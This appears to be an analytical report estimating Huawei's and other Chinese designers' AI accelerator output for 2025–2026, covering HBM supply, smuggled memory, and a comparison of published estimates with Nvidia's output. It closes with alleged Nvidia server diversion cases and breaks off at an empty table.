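Samsung and SK Hynix told Bloomberg, and later The Information, that they comply with export rules. SK Hynix also told The Information that it hadn't supplied Huawei since 2020. Both statements could be true even if memory they sold legally to others later reached Huawei.

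Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled memory from the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish. It goes through these steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. It sets a baseline for normal monthly revenue, say $50 million.
2. It treats anything above the baseline as sales of smuggled memory. If revenue reaches $110 million, the excess is $60 million.
3. It divides the excess by an assumed price of $15 per GB, which gives 4 million GB.
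4. It assumes that 80% goes to Huawei, or 3.2 million GB. That is enough for 20,000 working 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield.

The method depends on a baseline, which the memory market has made hard to set. According to Tom's Hardware, CXMT's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than eight times what it had been a year earlier. Its factories had not grown nearly that much, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. A distributor could also have reported much higher revenue while selling the same number of ordinary memory chips as before. Other innocent explanations for higher revenue include legal HBM sales to customers outside China, new design projects at Faraday and customers ordering early because they expected prices to rise.

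The price of $15 per GB is probably too low for 2026. Epoch AI describes it as very conservative when calculating what a huge smuggling operation would cost in 2028, but in the revenue method a low price makes the estimate larger, because the same revenue buys more memory. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year, which is about $167 per GB for a 24 GB stack. This is a street price inside China, and a distributor at the start of the chain would receive much less, but probably still more than $15 per GB.

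The estimates depend heavily on price, as working backwards from the chip counts shows. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory was enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 of the 96 GB version of the 950DT in 2026. If Epoch AI applied an 80% packaging yield, these figures imply excess revenue of about $450 million in 2025 and $180 million in 2026.

| Price per GB | 910Cs, 2025 | 950DTs, 2026 |
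|---|---|---|
| $15 | 150,000 | 80,000 |
| $30 | 75,000 | 40,000 |
| $60 | 37,500 | 20,000 |

Counting both companies' revenue could also inflate the estimate. If Faraday buys memory from CoAsia and resells it, the same stack appears in both companies' sales.

However, revenue from two companies doesn't account for memory that arrived through others. The Information also reported that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM. A model of Huawei's stock would not count that memory because it would never appear in Huawei's purchases. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative and says it should be treated as a scenario.

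### What CXMT and XMC can supply

Reports of Chinese HBM production have been premature before. In 2024 Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a claim that CXMT was already making HBM2 in volume, about two years early. But in April 2026 ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT was likely to miss its target of mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of the year. CXMT was ordering only enough materials to make samples, and an industry source doubted that volume production would start in 2026.

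CXMT has since moved on to HBM3E. In October 2026 Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months, according to CNews. They put the yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon are testing it and could use it in products in 2027. An analyst at Counterpoint Research called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale", according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

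XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building a line since early 2024 to make 3,000 HBM wafers a month, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production. South China Morning Post's *Huawei, chip maker Wuhan Xinxin develop high bandwidth memory chips* reported in 2024 that XMC was developing HBM with Huawei, but both companies denied it.

Epoch AI bases its forecast on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will use for HBM. It assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei.

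| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers for HBM, per month at year-end | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of CXMT's memory wafers | | 8.6% | 13.1% | 20% |
| Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's HBM | | 75% | 70% | 65% |

This gives Huawei enough Chinese HBM for about 240,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs in 2026. Each has four 24 GB stacks, so at an 80% packaging yield Huawei would need 1.2 million stacks, about 1.06 million from CXMT and 140,000 from XMC. CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million in total.

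The reported yield provides a check on the wafer forecast. Thirty thousand wafers a month would be 360,000 a year, but Epoch AI's timing adjustments cut 2026 output to about a quarter of that, or 90,000. CXMT would therefore need about 16 working stacks from each wafer. If a memory die measures 120 mm², an illustrative size, a wafer holds about 530 dies, or 66 stacks of eight. Sixteen working stacks out of 66 is a yield of 24%, within the range Reuters' sources gave.

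The forecast is therefore consistent with the reported yield, but it requires CXMT to have been making HBM in volume for much of 2026. The reporting describes samples in April and the start of limited HBM3E production near the end of the year. CXMT's HBM3E might also be too slow if it really performs like HBM3. A 950DT has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so each of its four stacks has to supply 1 TB/s, while the HBM3 standard allows about 0.8 TB/s per stack. However, Huawei's custom design could differ from what CXMT sells to others.

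CXMT also has a financial reason to move slowly on HBM. Its main business had a gross margin of almost 85% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. While most of its HBM stacks fail, using wafers for HBM instead of ordinary memory reduces its profit, unless Huawei or the government makes up the difference.

Huawei's plans suggest it doesn't expect to have enough Chinese HBM soon. It has reportedly told some customers that the Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) reports that a new Huawei HBM design is on the draft programme of a major chip conference in February 2027, but its manufacturer, yield and suitability for mass production are unknown.

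For these reasons, 240,000 is better treated as an upper limit for 2026 than as a central estimate. XMC's contribution is the least certain part, and without it the figure falls to about 210,000.

### The Ascend 950PR's substitute memory

Huawei avoided much of the HBM shortage by designing a chip, the 950PR, that probably doesn't need any, though it presents the chip's memory as its own HBM, called HiBL 1.0. TechRadar's *Huawei reveals its latest Nvidia H20 killer* (2026) describes a card built on the chip as having 112 GB of "proprietary HBM" that moves up to 1.4 TB/s. A Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted says Huawei developed its memory with CXMT.

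Epoch AI thinks the memory in Huawei's 950PR is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, than to HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities, though Epoch AI also considers it possible that CXMT designed something in between for Huawei. The photograph and the low speed support this view, and so do the quantities. Building 750,000 working 950PRs with 128 GB each takes 120 million GB at an 80% packaging yield, equivalent to 7.5 million of the 16 GB stacks in the 910C. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, so the memory can't be ordinary HBM from CXMT in those quantities, whatever Huawei calls it.

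The substitute works better for reading prompts than for writing answers. When a model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, it processes many tokens at once, so each pass through its parameters does a lot of arithmetic. Writing the answer, called decode, depends more on memory speed. If a model reads 100 GB of parameters per token and serves one user, the 950PR, at 1.6 TB/s, could write at most 16 tokens a second, and the 950DT, at 4 TB/s, could write at most 40. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR mainly for prefill and keeps scarce HBM for the 950DT.

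The 950PR is therefore less useful for decode than its H100e score suggests. Replacing HBM with LPDDR increases the number of chips more than their combined capability.

### Huawei's 2026 output by source of memory

Epoch AI adds up the number of chips that each source of memory would allow. It assumes that Huawei used the memory smuggled in 2025 for that year's 910Cs, which left enough stockpiled memory to make another 150,000 in 2026.

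| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Substitute for HBM, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM2E, 150,000 of them thanks to smuggling in 2025 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | about 880,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up about a third of the units but 44% of the computing power, because the 910C is the more powerful chip. The total number of units matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but this doesn't confirm the mix of chips.

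The 950PR figure, the largest in the table, is a reported Huawei sales plan, so it doesn't show how many chips Huawei's memory suppliers could support. The 950DT rows are doubtful because of the reported delivery times. 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the large systems built from 950DTs were still in testing and would ship in volume around the end of 2026 or early 2027. It also reports that Huawei had deployed the 950DT at scale since August, starting with its own cloud service, and that some new orders wouldn't arrive until the second half of 2027. Huawei may have made many 950DTs in 2026 that customers will only receive in 2027, but a shortage of HBM would also explain the long wait.

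If Huawei made no 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, the total would be 1.26 million units, or about 760,000 H100e. If the stockpile was also as small as two full years of shipments imply, the 910C figure would fall by about 220,000, leaving a total of about 1.04 million units, or 580,000 H100e.

The type of smuggled memory also affects the mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes it was HBM3 or HBM3E, but the allegation against CoAsia and Faraday concerns HBM2E, which the 950DT can't use. The same amount of HBM2E would be enough for about 60,000 910Cs instead of the 80,000 950DTs. The 910Cs would have slightly more total computing power, 48,000 H100e instead of 40,000.

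### Why the 2025 forecast was so much lower

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026, and that without more foreign HBM Huawei couldn't make a million Ascends. A year later Epoch AI expected 1.5 million. Most of the difference comes from sources of memory that the first forecast left out.

| Source of memory | Patel and colleagues, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
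|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | 240,000 950DTs |
| Stockpiled HBM | None left | 280,000 910Cs |
| Smuggled HBM | Assumed to be zero | 150,000 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs |
| Substitute memory | Unsuitable for leading models | 750,000 950PRs |

The forecasts for Chinese HBM have hardly changed. Patel and colleagues earlier expected 2 million stacks from CXMT, which would hold 32 million GB if they were the 16 GB stacks that the 910C uses. Epoch AI's forecast implies about 37 million GB from CXMT and XMC together, of which Huawei gets about 29 million. Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would get all of CXMT's HBM and that no packages would fail. With an 80% packaging yield, 2 million stacks would be enough for 200,000 finished 910Cs.

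The 950PR accounts for more than half of the difference between the two totals. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the most advanced models and for serving large numbers of users. They may still be right about the 950PR's limits, but Huawei found a use for the chip in prefill, and customers were willing to buy it.

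## Published estimates put on one basis

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 accelerator production range from 200,000 to a million. They often measure different things, so the size of the real disagreement is unclear. Comparing them requires converting each figure to finished packages, noting whether it includes accelerators with stockpiled foreign dies, and multiplying by each model's H100e score.

### Who said 200,000

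The lowest figure, about 200,000 chips, comes from two US Commerce Department officials, who used it in June 2025 to mean different things. According to Wccftech, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick estimated that China as a whole could make that many advanced chips, of the kind that train AI models or run smartphones. He can't have meant to include phone processors, because Huawei alone ships tens of millions of phones a year.

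Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that on 12 June Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, whether Lutnick's figure was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler answered only for Huawei, saying, according to Swarajya, that its "Ascend chip production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". That is an upper limit on capacity, whereas most of the higher estimates count chips made or shipped. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned lawmakers against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly.

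Kessler's bureau probably had better information than anyone else outside Huawei and its suppliers. TSMC was cooperating with it on the Sophgo case, and the bureau can presumably see intelligence reports. But it hasn't published its method, and a low figure makes the controls it enforces look effective.

The department hasn't formally updated the number. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for more enforcement staff but gave no new estimate of Huawei's output. But according to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that unnamed officials had revised the outlook and expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

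### The other figures for 2025

The highest figure comes from Nvidia, which estimated in a report to the US government, reviewed by The Wire China, that Huawei sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell a million in 2025. Nvidia did no modelling of its own and cited CSIS, SemiAnalysis and several Wall Street firms, so the million figure is not independent evidence. Nvidia was also asking for permission to sell more chips in China, which gave it a reason to make Huawei look strong. Its range for 2024 is below SemiAnalysis's 507,000, but its figure for 2025 is above SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Nvidia's estimates therefore imply that Huawei's sales would at least double in a year, compared with a rise of about 59% in SemiAnalysis's.

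Bloomberg's September 2025 report, carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, cites anonymous sources who knew Huawei's internal plans. It says Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, and had reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for state-linked projects. The sources also gave a total of up to 1 million dies for 2025, including dies from inventory. They were closer to the factories than most others in this debate, but they were describing a plan.

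How many accelerators the million dies would make depends on whether the sources counted dies before or after packaging losses. They probably counted dies inside finished chips, because that matches their plan for 2026. The plan consisted of 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four. That makes 1.2 million dies plus 400,000, which is exactly the 1.6 million they gave for the year. The 600,000 910Cs alone would also need 1.6 million dies at a 75% packaging yield, but this is probably a coincidence. On this basis, the 300,000 910Cs of 2025 contain 600,000 of the million dies. That leaves up to 400,000 for 910Bs, for a total of up to 700,000 accelerators.

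*China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, gives a middle case of 400,000 Huawei 910Cs for 2025 and a high case of 800,000. McGuire did not measure either figure. The first is the highest public estimate he knew of, and the second is double that. He helped design the American chip controls and supports them, so high figures for Huawei work against his argument. He chose them to show that Huawei would trail Nvidia even on generous assumptions.

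McGuire's survey of other estimates seems to contain a mistake, however. He credits SemiAnalysis with forecasting only 200,000–300,000 finished accelerators for 2025, but Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 for that year, and 250,000–300,000 910Cs made with Chinese memory for 2026. Unless McGuire was using another SemiAnalysis publication, he probably assigned the 2026 figure to 2025. He therefore describes 800,000 as twice the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier.

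SemiAnalysis sells research to the chip industry and investors and has supply chain contacts that academics lack. Readers can't check most of its data, and the article with the 805,000 figure also argues for stricter controls on memory. Epoch AI publishes its model and inputs, so its work is much easier to check, but some of those inputs come from SemiAnalysis.

| Source | Published | Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Stockpiled foreign dies |
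|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | At or below 200,000 | Production capacity | Not stated |
| Nvidia, via The Wire China | 2025 | 1 million | Sales | Not stated, but the report cites the stockpile |
| Bloomberg's sources, via Gulf News | September 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs, up to 1 million dies | Planned output | Included |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Shipments | Included |
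| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 910Cs | Assumed output | Not separated |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | Output | Included |

### Converting the 2025 figures

Converting an estimate to H100e requires knowing the mix of models, because a 910C counts for more than twice as much as a 910B. ChinaTalk's totals for the two chips, which use Epoch AI's data, imply 0.34 H100e per 910B and 0.77 per 910C. The next table uses 0.34 and rounds 0.77 to 0.8.

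| Source | Accelerators | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 200,000 | 200,000 × 0.8 | 160,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, middle case | 400,000 | 400,000 × 0.8 | 320,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources | Up to 700,000 | 300,000 × 0.8 + 400,000 × 0.34 | Up to 376,000 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Its own conversion | 530,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 653,000 × 0.8 + 152,000 × 0.34 | 574,000 |
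| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 800,000 × 0.8 | 640,000 |
| Nvidia | 1 million | 1 million × 0.71 | 710,000 |

Two of these conversions involve a guess. Kessler didn't name a model, so 160,000 is based on the assumption that he meant the 910C. Nvidia's mix isn't public, so 0.71 is the average from Patel and colleagues' mix.

McGuire's high case and Epoch AI's estimate contain the same number of accelerators, but McGuire's has about 20% more computing power because he treats every chip as a 910C. The accelerator totals from Bloomberg's sources and SemiAnalysis are only about 15% apart, but SemiAnalysis's includes more than twice as many 910Cs.

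### How much of the gap is real

SemiAnalysis's figure is four times Kessler's, and Nvidia's is five times Kessler's. Kessler could plausibly have been counting any of three things, and how much of these gaps comes from definitions depends on which.

Kessler may have meant accelerators with Chinese logic dies, which is the definition of domestic production. JP Morgan expected Chinese foundries to make 600,000–650,000 dies for Huawei in 2025. At two dies per 910C and a 75% packaging yield, that is enough for 225,000–245,000 accelerators, slightly more than his limit. If he was counting these, the TSMC stockpile explains more than 90% of the difference between his figure and SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI suggested that he counted only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain. That reading is too strict, because CXMT was still making HBM samples in April 2026, so requiring Chinese memory would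 have given a figure close to zero.

He may instead have meant the 910Cs that Huawei was offering customers, which also numbered 200,000. The match could be a coincidence, but American officials might well have heard the figure Huawei was giving its customers. The next table starts from 200,000 and adds what that figure leaves out.

| | Accelerators | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 910Cs for outside customers | 200,000 | 160,000 |
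| With the 910Cs that Huawei reserved | 300,000 | 240,000 |
| With 910Bs made from the remaining dies | Up to 700,000 | Up to 376,000 |
| Patel and colleagues' total | 805,000 | 574,000 |

On this reading, definitions explain up to 500,000 of the 605,000 missing accelerators (83%), but only about half of the missing computing power, because the remaining disagreement is about how many of the chips were 910Cs.

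The third possibility is that Kessler meant all Ascend chips, whatever dies they used, as his words literally suggest. In that case the whole gap is real, and he was almost certainly wrong, because Huawei planned 300,000 910Cs for the year, not counting 910Bs.

The phrase "production capacity" best fits the first reading, since a stockpile isn't capacity. So different definitions probably explain at least four fifths of the fourfold gap in the number of accelerators. They don't explain the remaining difference between SemiAnalysis's 805,000 and Nvidia's million. Nvidia's figure is probably an optimistic forecast.

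Two disagreements remain after these adjustments. Bloomberg's sources put the number of 910Cs in 2025 at 300,000, while SemiAnalysis puts it at 653,000. The second disagreement, over how many dies SMIC made, matters more for estimating domestic production. JP Morgan's forecast is about a quarter of the 2.5 million that Patel and colleagues expected.

Cambricon's reported yield supports the lower number. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that only about 20% of the company's largest dies worked. SMIC makes those dies on N+2, the process it uses for the 910B and 910C. If Cambricon's dies are about as large as the Ascend die, that yield fits the higher of the two defect densities used earlier. At that density, 2.5 million Ascend dies would have taken about half of the advanced wafers that the Wall Street Journal reports for all of China, which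 is hard to reconcile with the low share that Patel and colleagues describe.

A total of 700,000–800,000 accelerators looks reasonable. The estimates near 800,000 are not fully independent, because Epoch AI and Nvidia both drew on SemiAnalysis. But Bloomberg's sources give up to 700,000. UDN reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources expected 1.5 million in 2026, twice the 2025 figure, which implies about 750,000 for 2025.

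### Forecasts and counts for 2026

The estimates for 2026 differ even more, partly because some of their authors were writing before the Ascend 950PR went on sale.

| Source | Published | Figure for 2026 | What it counts | Stockpiled foreign parts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | Chips that Chinese HBM allows | Excluded | 200,000–240,000 |
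| Bloomberg's sources, via Gulf News | September 2025 | 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new chip | Planned output | Included | 530,000 |
| US officials, via Tom's Hardware | December 2025 | "A few million" 910Cs | Production capacity | Not stated | 2.4 million, if "a few" is three |
| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | 1 million or 2 million | Assumed output | Not separated | 650,000 or 1.3 million |
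| Wall Street Journal's sources, via UDN | July 2026 | 1.5 million | Expected shipments | Not stated | 630,000–975,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Output | Included | 880,000 |

The conversion for Bloomberg's sources treats the new chip as a 950, worth 0.5 H100e. They said it had four dies and seemed to mean the 950DT, which has two logic dies. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows what look like separate input and output dies beside the logic dies, so the sources may have counted those too. McGuire assumed an equal mix of 910Cs and 950s.

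The Wall Street Journal's total of 1.5 million chips includes about 750,000 950s. If the other 750,000 are all 910Bs, the total is 630,000 H100e, and if they are all 910Cs, it is 975,000. Epoch AI's figure falls between these because Epoch AI expects fewer 910Cs and more 950s. The two totals of 1.5 million only weakly confirm each other, because both may be based on the same Huawei sales plan for the 950PR.

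The officials' "few million" can't be finished 910Cs. Three million 910Cs would need 24 million HBM stacks even if no package failed, and Chinese companies had collected only about 13 million before the ban. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of logic dies, since Patel and colleagues thought China would have enough of them for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. If so, the officials' estimate rose from a ceiling of 200,000 in June to a few million in December partly because they were counting something different. TrendForce, however, presents the December figure as a sharp rise from June's.

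Moolenaar objected to the estimate in a letter to Lutnick that December (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He pointed out that the critical parts of the 910C came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, and said it was far from clear that China could make the chip at scale without them, "or even at all". The objection is sound against a forecast of finished chips but weaker against a forecast of logic dies, since SMIC had already made some for the 910 series.

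Nvidia's report also estimated, according to The Wire China, that SMIC would have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026 and would by then be making 50,000 a month. The 700,000 is a running total and the monthly rate is equivalent to 600,000 a year, so the two shouldn't be added. At a 75% packaging yield, 700,000 910Cs need about 1.9 million working dies. That is close to the minimum of 1.8 million SMIC dies that the balance gives for a stockpile of 2.0 million, and about twice the minimum for a stockpile of 2.9 million. Nvidia may therefore have been about right, but only if the stockpile was near the low end or SMIC also made many dies that Huawei didn't need.

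*Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*, an October 2026 article in the Vietnamese provincial newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, gives the newest count. It reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 Ascends in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI's total for 2025 was 2.7 times the first-half figure. If 2026 follows the same pattern, Huawei will ship about 1.5 million, which agrees with the two most recent forecasts. If the second half only matches the first, the total will be 1.14 million.

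The article doesn't say who made the count, and it credits Nvidia with 678,000 chips and 34% of the Chinese market in the same six months, although Nvidia's chief executive has said that its share there has fallen to zero. The count may include weaker cards, old stock or chips that arrived through third countries, but 572,000 still deserves less weight than the estimates in the table. Huawei's Xu Zhijun said in autumn 2026 that Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China by Huawei's estimate, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* found no sales figures behind the claim. Xu also said that Huawei had no plans for large exports because demand at home exceeded supply. If so, Huawei's sales in China in 2026 are close to its output.

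### Cambricon and the other designers

Most published totals count only Huawei. ChinaTalk's count, made in 2026, includes nine other designers. Its figures for them are cumulative sales, and some stop in mid-2025.

| Designer | Accelerators | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (910B and 910C) | 1,250,000 | 700,800 | 0.56 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
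| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |

The nine smaller designers sold almost as many accelerators as Huawei, 1.2 million against 1.25 million, but with less than a third of the total computing power. An estimate of China's total unit sales can therefore be nearly double an estimate of Huawei's, even though the computing power is less than a third higher. If the same ratio held in 2025, the smaller designers would have added about 150,000 H100e to Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 for Huawei. That is probably too high, because their count includes some sales from before 2024, while ChinaTalk's count for Huawei begins in 2024.

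ChinaTalk considers these totals more reliable than its smuggling estimates because many come from company reports, and it expects stock market listings to reveal more. But company reports give sales without showing where the dies were made. These designers could order from TSMC when Huawei couldn't, so estimating China's own production means subtracting any TSMC-made dies from their totals, as with Huawei's. Nobody has published a teardown count that would allow this.

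Cambricon's output is the easiest to track because the company publishes its production. Epoch AI estimates that it made 110,000 accelerators in 2025. At ChinaTalk's figure of 0.26 H100e each, that comes to about 28,600 H100e, or 5% of Huawei's output. McGuire reached 12% by comparing the 300,000 chips that Cambricon hoped to sell in 2026 with Huawei's output in 2025.

Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, nearly four times the 127,673 it made in 2025. Only about 300,000 of the 500,000 would be its large Siyuan 590 and 690 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. That is close to JP Morgan's forecast of 300,000–350,000, which counted large chips. At the 590's rating, 300,000 chips would add about 78,000 H100e, and the newer 690 may raise that. Tom's Hardware doubts that Cambricon can get enough memory for all of them.

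### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

McGuire calculated that 800,000 910Cs would equal 5.3% of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2025, according to The Wire China. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips, 80% of them Blackwells and the rest from the older generation that includes the H100. ChinaTalk rates one Blackwell model, the B200, at about 2.5 H100s. If every Blackwell matched the B200, Nvidia would have made 9.9 million H100e, and Huawei's share would be 6.5%. McGuire rates Nvidia's best chip at about five times the 910C, or 4 H100e. If every Blackwell were that fast, the share would be 4.2%. His 5.3% is between the two and implies that Nvidia made about 12 million H100e.

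Using the same 12 million for every estimate, Huawei's share of Nvidia's 2025 computing power is:

- 1.3% on Kessler's figure
- up to 3.1% on that of Bloomberg's sources
- 4.4% on Epoch AI's
- 4.8% on Patel and colleagues'
- 5.9% on Nvidia's own

The choice of estimate hardly affects the conclusion that Huawei was far behind, but it greatly changes the figure for China's own output. JP Morgan's die forecast would allow 225,000–245,000 accelerators, equivalent to 180,000–195,000 H100e, or about 1.5% of Nvidia's total.

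Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e are 3.8% of that, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each does roughly seven times as much arithmetic. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's share is a similar 4% in 2026 and falls to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei makes 4 million chips that year.

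Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites public estimates that American firms would make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese firms in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026. China's output would then be at most 5% of America's in 2025 and at most 2% in 2026. The 2026 ratio is about twice Epoch AI's, partly because it covers all American firms and not just Nvidia. It also dates from December 2025, when forecasters expected the HBM shortage to cut Huawei's output.

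Comparisons of stock give very different percentages. UDN relays an estimate from the research firm Bernstein that China's AI computing power in 2025 was 14% of America's. That probably includes Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had bought, so it isn't an estimate of Chinese production. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China, including imported and smuggled ones, total about 1.8 million H100e.

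All these shares use peak arithmetic rates. McGuire writes that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to be about 60% as good as an H100 in practice, compared with 80% on paper. Using the 60% figure would cut the contribution of every 910C by a quarter and lower his own estimate from 5.3% to 4%. The result reflects only DeepSeek's software and workloads, so it is a reasonable adjustment for training and running similar models but not a general conversion factor.

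### A checklist for a new figure

1. Find the person who first gave the number and read the exact words. Lutnick and Kessler both said 200,000, but one meant China and the other meant Huawei.
2. Settle the unit. "Chips" can mean dies or packages. The House Select Committee's letter speaks of nearly three million chips that TSMC made for Huawei's proxy, but those were dies, enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs.
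3. Check the period. A monthly rate at the end of a year, a total for the year and a running total since 2024 can differ several times over.
4. Split the figure by model before converting it to H100e. If the source doesn't give a mix, calculate the result for the weakest and the strongest likely mix and keep both.
5. Ask whether the figure includes stockpiled dies or memory. If it does, subtract the accelerators with TSMC dies before calling the rest domestic production.
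6. Test it against memory. Multiply the number of 910Cs by eight stacks, allow for packaging losses, and compare the result with what Huawei could have had. For the 950DT with 96 GB, multiply by four.
7. Test it against wafers. At SMIC's likely yields, 100,000 working 910Cs a year need between about 500 and 1,600 wafers a month.
8. Separate plans from results. Huawei's targets, which Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources, show what the company hoped to make.
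9. Trace the inputs. If three estimates all use SemiAnalysis's data, they count as one.
10. Consider what the source wants. An official defending export controls, a company trying to sell chips in China and a chipmaker courting customers may all give honest figures, but each has a reason to choose the definition that suits its case.

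## How finished Nvidia chips are routed through front companies

Totals for China's computing power often include Nvidia accelerators that reached the country without an American licence. These chips don't count as China's own production, because smuggling changes only their owner and location. Analysts still have to distinguish them from Huawei's chips, which run in the same data centres.

### What prosecutors allege

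In the schemes described in American court cases, a proxy company, which prosecutors often call a front, orders chips that it may legally buy. Its paperwork names an end user, in a place where the sale is allowed, who will supposedly keep them. A broker then sends the chips on to China. Because the paperwork describes a legal sale, the seller's records can look normal.

The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging three men with conspiring to divert American servers containing Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the scheme started around October 2023, the month the United States tightened its limits on accelerators. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, which is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker that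 is not a defendant.

The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes an alleged route in which a company in Southeast Asia ordered Nvidia servers, and members of the scheme had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

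One of the three men, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and obstructing justice. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed sales in the company's Taiwan office, is a fugitive. Liaw and Chang are presumed innocent, and no jury has tested the evidence. Sun's plea doesn't establish how much of the $2.5 billion went to China.

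Two smaller cases involve proxies inside the United States. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over Janford Realtor, a Florida company. Prosecutors allege that the company never did any real estate business and that it bought Nvidia chips and sent them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December 2025 the department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in which Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports.

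| Case | Amount | What the amount measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
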